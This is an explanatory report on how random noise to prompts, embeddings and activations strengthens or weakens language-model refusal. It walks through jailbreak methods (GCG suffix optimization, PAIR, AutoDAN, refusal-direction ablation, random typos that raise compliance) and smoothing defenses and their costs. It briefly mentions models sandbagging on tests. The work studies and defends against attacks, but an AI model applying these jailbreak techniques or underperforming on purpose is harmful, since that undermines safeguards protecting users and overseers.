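# Random noise and language model safety: when it strengthens refusal and when it weakens it

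## Refusal, jailbreaks and the places where noise can enter a language model

Developers of chatbots train their models to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt altered so that the model answers such a request anyway. Random noise, such as random changes to a prompt's characters, can stop a jailbreak or act as one. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) took jailbreaks that end in a machine-optimized string of odd characters and randomly changed about 10% of the characters in that string. For some kinds of change, fewer than 1% of the jailbreaks still worked. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly changed characters in plain harmful requests and found that models then answered requests they had refused. With 25 altered versions of each request, the success rate rose by about 11 to 21 percentage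 points.

### How a chat model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of an answer of $H$ tokens, after a prompt of $n$ tokens, as a product of these steps:

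$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. An answer that opens with "I cannot" is therefore unlikely to go on to give instructions, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" is quite likely to. The software can either always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

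Before safety training, a model will answer most harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base version, trained only to continue text, produced harmful output for 68.6% of them, and the chat version for none. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, first to imitate good answers written by people and then to generate answers that a reward signal scores highly.

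The lesson a model learns this way can be surprisingly narrow. The chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never completing it to completing it more than half the time. They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the reward stage, where a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalizes it for continuing from one. If safety depends mostly on the first few tokens, a disturbance that changes those tokens can change the whole answer.

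This picture is somewhat less accurate for models trained with newer methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer. Some developers have also moved away from a strict choice between answering and declining. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which appeared with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes training that penalizes unsafe output and otherwise rewards helpfulness. When asked for the wiring details of a fireworks display, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and offered a checklist for vendors. Much of the research on noise used older open models such as Vicuna and Llama, for which a simple split between answering and declining is more accurate.

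### What a judge measures

A refusal is an answer that declines a harmful request, and its opposite is compliance. The program or model that decides which of the two an answer is goes by the name of judge. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in compliance, as the judge scores them. If $\mathrm{JB}(R)$ is 1 when the judge finds a response $R$ objectionable and 0 otherwise, then for prompts $P_1, \dots, P_n$

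$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(P_j)).$$

Early judges only searched for phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about thirty strings, including "I'm sorry", "illegal" and even "Hello!".

A model badly disturbed by noise writes gibberish. A phrase-matching judge scores this as a successful attack because it contains no apology. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as judge and always counts incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish lowers its attack success rate. A low attack success rate under noise can therefore mean either that the model refused or only that its answers were incoherent.

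Judges also make plain errors. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six of them with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. Three of the six:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Phrase matching | 80% | 23% | 16% |
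| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

They chose Llama Guard because they considered it worse to label a harmless answer a jailbreak than to miss a real one, but it missed nearly half of the real jailbreaks.

Automatic judges did much worse in a larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People labeled 6,642 answers on a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, with partial compliance and above counting as harmful. On average, four automatic judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. The sample was hard because the labelers saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result isn't the error rate on ordinary refusals. The sample is close to the right one, though, for evaluating an attack that tries many random variants and keeps any hit. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one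 false hit in 25 harmless answers is $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%. Best-of-N is an attack that makes random character changes and samples up to 10,000 answers per request. The audit found that a disproportionate share of its reported success comes from such errors.

### Three kinds of prompt

Noise can act on three quite different prompts, and results for one needn't hold for another.

Safety-trained models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests, which contain no text beyond the request itself. Without noise, the models that Korznikov and colleagues tested complied with none of 100, so noise could only raise the attack success rate or leave it at zero. When a jailbreak already works, its success rate has more room to fall than to rise. This difference in starting rates alone explains some of the apparent conflict between the two bodies of evidence.

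A suffix attack leaves the request intact and appends a machine-optimized string. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou and colleagues. The attacker fixes a target opening $x^\star$, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and searches for the suffix that makes this opening most probable, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

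At each step the algorithm uses the model's gradients (estimates of how the loss responds to each token) to shortlist promising replacements at every position in the suffix. It then tests a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues got harmful answers from Vicuna, an open chat model, for 99 of 100 requests. The objective covers only the opening of the answer, which works because, as Qi and colleagues explain, a shallowly trained model tends to continue after an affirmative opening. The objective doesn't reward suffixes for still working after their characters are changed. The resulting strings look like gibberish, and the search takes about 256,000 queries per request by Chao and colleagues' count.

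A semantic attack puts the request into fluent language, for instance as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) count a prompt as semantic if it reads as ordinary text by statistical measures and has no compact part whose removal would neutralize it. People wrote the first such prompts by hand. Chao and colleagues automated the work with PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which an attacker language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. After a failure, the attacker gets the exchange back and tries again. PAIR runs thirty parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4 and 4% with Llama 2. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR as a token-level attack, like GCG, but its prompts are readable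 persuasion and role-play, so the semantic group seems the better fit.

### Where noise can enter

The software first cuts a prompt's characters into tokens. It then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding; tokens that the model uses in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes new lists of numbers from the old ones. These intermediate lists are the activations, the model's running working-out of the text. The weights are the fixed numbers, set in training, that determine what each layer computes. After the last layer come the probabilities for the next token, and the choice of one. Noise can enter at any of these stages:

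- Characters: Robey and colleagues insert random characters into a prompt, replace scattered ones, or overwrite a contiguous patch.
- Whole-prompt rewrites: a defense called Semantic Smoothing, one of six that Pratap and colleagues audited, has a model paraphrase, summarize or translate the prompt.
- Token embeddings: Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add random noise to the embedding vectors and combine the results at every output token.
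- Activations: Korznikov and colleagues add a random vector at one layer, which raises compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.
- Weights: Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add noise to a model's weights to expose deliberate underperformance on tests.
- Choice of the next token: Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, varied only the temperature and the random seed, and 18–28% of 876 harmful prompts drew a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

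The last kind of noise is present in most ordinary chatbot use, even when no attacker or defender adds any. It also makes the other five harder to study, because an experiment that changes characters and samples answers at random mixes two sources of noise. Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling.

These kinds of noise differ in how finely an experimenter can control them. Noise in an embedding or an activation can be made arbitrarily small. The smallest possible change to a text is one character, but even that can make the tokenizer split a word into entirely different tokens, while a paraphrase may change every character and keep the meaning.

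### The refusal direction

Each activation is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction in this space. The recipe is short. Run the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, average the activations $h$ at a given layer and token position for each set, and subtract:

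$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h]$$

Adding $r$ to the activations on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it. On a harmful prompt one can instead delete whatever part of the activation lies along $r$, leaving the rest as it was:

$$h' = h - \frac{\langle h, r\rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

Done at every layer and token, this makes the model comply.

Jailbreaks seem to produce a similar effect through the prompt. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimized suffix suppressed the refusal direction and a random suffix did not, so odd characters alone weren't responsible. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured six jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR, and found that all of them weakened the activations' alignment with this direction, by up to 83%. They describe current models as fail-open,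 meaning that the models comply when part of the refusal mechanism fails, whereas a fail-closed model would refuse.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a useful simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Recognizing harm is also partly separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbroken model complied with a request while still representing it internally as harmful. Noise could therefore damage the recognition of harm, the step from recognition to refusal, or the ability to write a useful answer, and each failure affects safety differently.

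### The disagreement

Researchers who build defenses from noise hold that jailbreaks are more fragile than the refusal of a plainly harmful request, so random changes tend to break the jailbreak first. A defense can use this difference by running the model on several noisy copies of a prompt and taking a vote. Under stated assumptions, the protection is mathematically guaranteed.

Researchers who find that noise does harm argue that refusal is fragile because safety training makes only a shallow change to a model that can still answer. On this view, random changes can remove the refusal and leave the answer usable. An attacker can also keep trying new noise until one attempt succeeds, so it is dangerous if refusal fails even rarely.

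Experiments show that noise can strengthen refusal and that it can weaken it, so the first question is what determines which effect is stronger in a given case. The second is whether the guarantees, whose mathematics comes from image classifiers that output a label, still hold for a model that refuses by writing text.

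## Defenses that add noise and take a vote

Noise defenses rely on optimized suffixes being fragile. GCG's search doesn't select for suffixes that survive edits, whereas the request before the suffix is in ordinary language, which a model can usually understand despite several typos. In 2023, Robey and colleagues used this difference to build a defense called SmoothLLM. Later teams changed the kind of noise but still made noisy copies of the prompt and combined the results. Researchers call these systems smoothing defenses. None of them requires retraining the model, and most need only its answers, so a developer can add one to a closed model such as GPT-4.

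### How SmoothLLM works

Robey and colleagues first measured how fragile the suffixes are. GCG suffixes worked in 98% of cases on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Random changes to between 5% and 20% of a suffix's characters at least halved these rates in nearly every test. (For the drop to below 1% at 10% edits, the paper's text names insertions and patches, and the figure's caption names replacements.)

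SmoothLLM applies the same edits to any incoming prompt:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. In each copy, change a fraction $q$ of the characters at random. The software can insert a new character after each selected one ("insert"), replace each selected one ("swap") or overwrite a contiguous stretch ("patch"). The new characters come from an alphabet of 100.
3. Run the model on every noisy copy, and have a judge label each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if not.
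4. Take a vote. If $J$ of the $N$ answers have the label 1, the result $V$ is 1 when $J/N > \gamma$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold $\gamma$ is normally 1/2.
5. Pick at random one of the answers whose label matches $V$, and return it.

A tie counts as 0, so with an even number of copies the system leans slightly toward refusal. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where one would begin. Attacked prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At $q = 10\%$, the software picks 16 characters to change, on average about nine in the suffix and seven in the request. The defense works only if the model can still read the request despite those seven changes.

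The vote makes an unreliable effect reliable. Suppose that each noisy copy independently ends without a jailbreak with probability $\alpha$. The attack gets through only if fewer than half of the copies end that way, so the vote stops it with probability

$$\Pr[V=0] = 1 - \sum_{k < N/2} \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\,\alpha^{k}(1-\alpha)^{N-k}.$$

For ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. For $\alpha = 0.4$, it is 37%, slightly worse than with a single copy. So voting helps when the noise stops the jailbreak on most copies, but can make the defense weaker when it doesn't.

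How well a single noisy copy does is a bit unclear. According to the appendix, the fragility measurement came from runs of the whole defense with 2 to 10 copies, so the figure of under 1% probably already includes the vote. With two copies and 10% swaps, 13.9% of GCG attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. An attack on two copies succeeds only if the judge labels both answers as jailbreaks, so a single copy must have failed at least that often. (Some of these failures may be confused answers that the phrase-matching judge miscounted.) A drop from 98% to something like 14% or more is still large, but the vote contributes more to the defense than the figure of under 1% suggests.

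### Results on suffixes and on persuasion

With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. SmoothLLM also brought the success rates of two other suffix attacks close to zero: AmpleGCG, a model that writes GCG-style suffixes, and RandomSearch, which combines a hand-written template with a suffix found by trial and error. For the main chart, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for $N$ and $q$ and reported the best combination. A developer has to choose both values in advance, so will probably get somewhat less protection.

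A comparison with fixed settings ($N = 10$, $q = 5\%$) on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of harmful requests, avoids this problem. It gives these attack success rates:

| Attack and defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defense | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defense | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
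| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It takes much less compute than running the model ten times and did just as well against GCG, so gibberish suffixes alone are not much of a reason to use a vote. The results on PAIR are better evidence for SmoothLLM, because PAIR's prompts are fluent and the filter mostly misses them. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success roughly in half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although Robey and colleagues designed it for suffix attacks. On GPT-3.5, they report a 29-fold reduction in the main text, but the rates in this comparison give about a sixfold reduction, and the filter achieved most of that too.

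Robey and colleagues also tried to attack SmoothLLM directly. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide because it edits characters at random and then takes a vote. Averaging gradients over the noisy copies also fails, because the character edits give the copies different numbers of tokens, so their gradients differ in size. They therefore built a substitute that changes tokens instead of characters, optimized suffixes against it and tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is decent evidence that GCG doesn't adapt easily to the defense, but much weaker evidence about attacks that need no gradients, such as PAIR, which needs only the target's answers.

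### What the noise costs

SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model runs by $N$. The waiting time grows much less, presumably because the hardware can process the copies in parallel. With insertions on Vicuna, a prompt took 3.5 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. GCG needs about 90 minutes on the same type of processor to produce one suffix, and Robey and colleagues conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker. That holds for a single attack, but the defender must also run the extra copies for every harmless question, and harmless questions presumably make up most of the traffic.

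The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, patch edits with $q = 5\%$ and 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps with only two copies lowered Llama 2's score to 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. On a second test, OpenBookQA, Llama 2 scored only 33.8% without any defense and 24.8% with 20 copies and swaps, about what guessing gives on four-option questions, although Robey and colleagues describe the losses on this test as small.

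Three later teams measured the damage on a test of 541 instructions whose requirements software can check, such as writing only in lowercase. All three found that SmoothLLM cut Vicuna's score by about half or more. The score fell from 46.8% to 18.7% in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), from 47% to 24% in the tests by Hase and colleagues, and from 38.1% to 19.8%, on a smaller Vicuna, in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Scores fall partly because the last step of the procedure returns an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt, even if the prompt was harmless. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks for a letter to a friend in all lowercase. After edits to a few words of the instruction, Vicuna wrote the letter with ordinary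 capitals.

Robey and colleagues proposed a fix they call a tilted vote. They raise the threshold to $(N-1)/N$, so that $V = 1$ requires all the answers to be jailbreaks, and when $V = 0$ they return the model's answer to the original, unedited prompt. They report that this restored the undefended score on the instruction test while GCG's success on Vicuna stayed at 0%. These claims are hard to reconcile with the rule as written. If the noise stops a jailbreak on just one copy, the rule returns the answer to the intact jailbreak, which is the answer the defense is supposed to block. The published description probably leaves out a step or reverses a condition.

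### Rewrites that keep the meaning

If random characters do too much damage to harmless prompts, a defense can use noise that doesn't garble the text. In Semantic Smoothing, Ji and colleagues have the model rewrite each copy in one of seven ways: correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate into French, summarize, paraphrase, or reformat as a structured document. The model samples its rewrites, so two paraphrases of the same prompt differ. The judge, the vote and the random choice of an answer work as in SmoothLLM, with ten copies.

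A rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning can still stop a semantic attack, even though the attack works through meaning. This seems to be because the rewrite can keep the request and drop the pretext. One PAIR prompt describes a fictional world where crime is legal and untraceable, casts the model as a character who must commit mail fraud, and then asks for the steps. A summary reduces this to a clause about a fictional story and a plain request for instructions. Correcting the spelling changes almost nothing, since PAIR's prompts contain few errors. Consistent with this, summaries reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna from 100% to 28%, while spelling correction reduced it only to 52%. Spelling correction did better on harmless instructions, where Vicuna scored 42.9% with it and 29.1% with summaries.

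Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrite for each prompt. They rewarded it when the model refused a jailbreak and when the model correctly answered a harmless prompt. After training, the network mostly chose summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts, so it works partly as a jailbreak detector. The table compares this method with SmoothLLM (swaps, $q = 10\%$) on 50 harmful requests. AutoDAN is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve hand-written jailbreaks, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older model.

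| Model and defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Vicuna, Semantic Smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2, none | 92% | 86% | 76% | 44.7% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2, SmoothLLM | 0% | 36% | 10% | 14.3% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2, Semantic Smoothing | 0% | 24% | 0% | 31.1% | 81.9% |
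| GPT-3.5, none | not tested | 92% | 58% | 60.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM | not tested | 60% | 8% | 38.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5, Semantic Smoothing | not tested | 28% | 0% | 58.7% | 90.3% |

The network was trained on GCG jailbreaks, PAIR jailbreaks and prompts from the instruction test, but not on the specific prompts used in the evaluation. It had not trained on AutoDAN or AlpacaEval at all, so those columns are a better guide to how it would do on unfamiliar prompts, and it did well on both. The rewriting requires one more model run per copy.

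When Vicuna paraphrased a request with a gibberish GCG suffix, the result was often a readable instruction. One paraphrase, for example, asked for a humorous explanation of identity theft using mathematical concepts, and Vicuna's answer to the original gibberish had done this. Ji and colleagues showed people one answer and two paraphrases, and the participants picked the paraphrase that belonged to the answer 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a sample of 100 paraphrases, 83 kept a recognizable trick, such as a role-play or an unusual output format, and 17 dropped the suffix entirely. Yet paraphrasing cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 12%. The trick therefore seems to work much less well in plain words than as the exact string of tokens that encoded it, which fits the defenders' claim that optimized suffixes are fragile.

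### Masking words and restoring them

In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, an overlapping team, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), mask a random share of the words in each copy and ask the model to fill in the gaps with words that fit. The model then answers the restored copies, and a vote follows as before. The idea comes from image classification, where researchers found that voting works better if noisy images are cleaned before they are classified. Image systems usually need a separately trained model to do the cleaning, but a language model can do it itself. When most of the words are masked, filling the gaps would change the meaning too much, so the software deletes the masked words instead.

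The experiment is especially useful for its scoring. Ji and colleagues count a defense as successful only if the model recognizes the request as harmful and declines it. If the model replies that it has trouble understanding the question, they count a failure, and they checked the answers by hand to separate the two. For GCG jailbreaks that had worked on the undefended Vicuna, their figures give the following breakdown (the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two):

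| Defense and share of text changed | Refused as harmful | Did not understand | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, 5% | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM, 15% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| SmoothLLM, 30% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Mask and restore, 5% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Mask and restore, 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mask and restore, 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With 30% edits, SmoothLLM let no attack through, but mostly because the prompt was no longer intelligible to Vicuna. A harmless question would presumably have gotten the same response. Robey and colleagues had the same problem with few copies and 20% edits. Llama 2 answered that the prompt was a series of unrelated words, and the phrase-matching judge counted that as a jailbreak, so the measured attack success rate rose instead of falling. The researchers call the noise level at which this starts the incoherency threshold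 and recommend keeping $q$ below it.

On PAIR jailbreaks from the undefended model, masking and restoring 30% of the words led to proper refusals for 86% of prompts, compared with 78% for masking without restoring and 72% for the best setting of SmoothLLM. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether the defended Vicuna remains a useful chatbot, but they did test another model, Alpaca, on two classification tasks. On the sentiment of film reviews, Alpaca scored 89% without a defense, 84% with masking alone and 90% with masking and restoration. On news topics, the figures were 85%, 82% and 84%. Restoration seems to recover most of the accuracy lost to masking, but it requires another model run for each copy.

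### Noise on embeddings and a vote on every token

Semantic Smoothing and self-denoising need a judge to label whole answers before the vote. RESTA, a defense by Hase and colleagues, needs no judge because it votes on individual tokens. It makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds random noise to each, leaving the developer's instructions to the model unchanged. The model predicts a next token from each noisy copy, and the most common prediction becomes the next token of the answer. RESTA appends this token, without noise, to every copy and repeats the procedure. After 20 tokens, it drops the noisy copies, and the model finishes the answer from the original prompt and those 20 tokens.

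Stopping after 20 tokens relies on the shallowness that Qi and colleagues documented, in which an answer that begins as a refusal usually remains one. It also limits the computation RESTA adds. For a 500-token answer, the model computes $10 \times 20 + 480 = 680$ next-token steps, about a third more than without a defense, plus the work of reading the prompt for each copy. SmoothLLM with ten copies would need 5,000 steps.

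Hase and colleagues tried noise in several directions. Plain noise moves an embedding $e$ in every direction equally. "Hard directional" noise only stretches or shrinks the vector,

$$h(e) = e + z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

on the theory that a token's meaning lies mostly in the direction of its embedding. The theory gets some support from the amounts of noise involved. Plain noise with $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.04 was enough to take GCG's success on Vicuna from near 94% to zero, while directional noise needed a $\sigma$ of up to about 1.2.

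With RESTA's directional noise at $\sigma = 1.0$, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84% to 30%. SmoothLLM reduced them to 7% and 66%. On AlpacaEval, with Vicuna's own answers as the reference, the score fell from 61.5% to 50.3% with RESTA and to 27.8% with SmoothLLM. RESTA preserved less of Vicuna's score on the instruction test, where it fell from 47% to 27.5%, barely above SmoothLLM's 24%. Weaker noise ($\sigma = 0.4$) kept most of the usefulness, with scores of 60.5% on AlpacaEval and 44.4% on the instruction test, but half of the PAIR prompts still succeeded. RandomSearch succeeded on Vicuna 96% of the time without a defense and 44% with RESTA. On Llama 2, RESTA cut its success from 69% to zero with hardly any loss of usefulness.

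To find out whether the gain came from the noise on embeddings or from the token-by-token vote, Hase and colleagues ran the same vote with character edits instead. GCG then succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna and PAIR 63%, so most of the gain seems to come from the noise on embeddings. The results look better than a deployed system's would, because Hase and colleagues picked the type and strength of noise separately for each attack, and all the attacks were ready-made prompts from a public collection that nobody had adapted to RESTA.

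### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

Lin and colleagues combined the two earlier strategies in May 2026. Their Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing first damages each copy with random character or word edits, then repairs it with one of the seven rewrites from Semantic Smoothing. They argue that the model may react unpredictably to a prompt full of random characters because it is unlike anything in the training data. They also say the repair turns the prompt back into normal text.

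Lin and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't also restore the jailbreak, because the damage affects a few words while the repair rephrases the entire prompt. Their ablation supports this for GCG. With damage alone, GCG still succeeded in 7.2% of cases on Vicuna and 10.3% on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model. With the repair added, the rates were 0% and 1.0%.

They also changed what the system returns. If the vote goes against compliance, the user gets one of the refusals. If it goes in favor, the model answers the original prompt, not a damaged copy. This is probably what the tilted vote was meant to achieve. The version with a learned choice of rewrites gave these results, each as the rate without the defense followed by the rate with it (AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that builds up and combines jailbreak strategies):

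| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2% → 0% | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% | 38.1% → 36.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4% → 0% | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 36.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% → 1.0% | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% | 61.6% → 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% | 63.2% → 61.2% |

This is the best published balance of safety and usefulness among the five defenses, although all four models were old by 2026. In the same tests on Vicuna, Semantic Smoothing with a learned choice of rewrites came close, letting through 22% of PAIR attacks and keeping an instruction score of 35.4%, so the initial damage adds only a little. The learned choice matters more, since Lin and colleagues' own method let through 36% and scored 30.5% when it picked rewrites at random. Answering the original prompt may explain part of the gain in usefulness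 over SmoothLLM, but they didn't test that change separately.

The full procedure took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for an undefended model. With two copies it took 1.6 seconds, and GCG's success on Llama 2 stayed at or below 1%.

### When the attacker knows about the defense

Most of the results so far come from replaying old jailbreaks. The researchers make a set of prompts that work on the undefended model and then feed them to the defended one. A real attacker can instead try prompts on the defended system and revise the ones that fail. PAIR does this without any changes, since it needs only answers. Lin and colleagues ran it directly against each defense and measured these success rates:

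| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| Semantic Smoothing, learned choice | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, learned choice | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% |
| Erase-and-Check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% |

The main criticism of the original SmoothLLM method is that it let through 60% of attacks on Vicuna, too many for a developer to rely on it. Robey and colleagues' own adaptive test couldn't have revealed this weakness because it used only GCG. The lower rate on Llama 2, 8%, mostly reflects the model itself, which resisted PAIR fairly well with no defense.

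Two earlier sets of experiments found similar results. In Ji and colleagues' tests of Semantic Smoothing, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests against an undefended Vicuna and on 48% to 62% with SmoothLLM, depending on the type of edit. In Ji and colleagues' self-denoising experiments, where PAIR had a budget of 20 queries, the undefended Vicuna properly refused 28% of requests. SmoothLLM raised this to between 42% and 56%, and masking with restoration raised it to between 58% and 68%. Across all three sets of experiments, two of them from overlapping teams, SmoothLLM prevented roughly a fifth to two fifths of PAIR's successes on Vicuna.

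The later methods seem to do much better. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing cut the success rate of adaptive PAIR on Vicuna from 98% to 22% with almost no loss of usefulness. The only defense in the table that did better was Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and refuses if any of the remaining versions looks harmful, but it halved Vicuna's score on the instruction test. However, PAIR is a 2023 attack, and a success rate of about one in five is still useful to an attacker with several requests to try.

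The table suggests that a PAIR attacker gains little from learning about SmoothLLM's vote, apparently because a persuasive prompt survives character edits anyway. PAIR prompts written against the undefended Vicuna already got past SmoothLLM 52% of the time, and letting the attacker adapt added only eight points. On the other three models it added two to six. Lin and colleagues compared character and word edits directly, using ten copies with 10% of the text changed. With character edits, GCG succeeded 3% to 10% of the time and PAIR 72% to 78%. With word edits, GCG succeeded 17% to 26% of the time and PAIR 50% to 60%. (The PAIR rates for character edits are well above the 52% for SmoothLLM in the main comparison, so the difference between the edits is more informative than the exact levels.) Character edits thus work better against a gibberish suffix and word edits against persuasion, but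 a defender has to choose between them before seeing the attack.

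## Random changes to a prompt that raise harmful answers

Experiments on noise as a defense mostly start from jailbreaks that already work. A deployed defense would add noise to every prompt, including plain harmful requests that the model would have refused. Vega and colleagues tested how random changes to such requests affect the model's responses.

### Random typos in plain requests

Vega and colleagues used the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench, a test set that covers 45 categories of harm. They altered each request in six ways, making 25 random variants with each method. Three methods replace, insert or delete single characters throughout the text. The other three add one unbroken string of random characters before, after or inside the request. Each change amounts to 5% of the request's length, which is within the range SmoothLLM uses. The team ran 17 models, most of them using only greedy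 decoding, so that all the randomness came from the prompts.

Vega and colleagues count a request as getting through if more than a share $\gamma$ of its 25 answers comply. SmoothLLM's vote uses the same formula with $\gamma = 1/2$, but here $\gamma$ was at most 0.08, so one to three compliant answers were enough, depending on the kind of change. An automatic judge can err on any of the 25 answers, so they set these thresholds after labeling 1,220 sets of answers by hand. For replaced characters, requiring three compliant answers instead of one lowered the rate of false successes from 19.7% to 4.9%.

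The table shows the share of unedited requests that each model answered and the gain in percentage points from each family of changes, averaged over its three members:

| Model | Unedited requests | Inserted strings | Character changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +7.0 |
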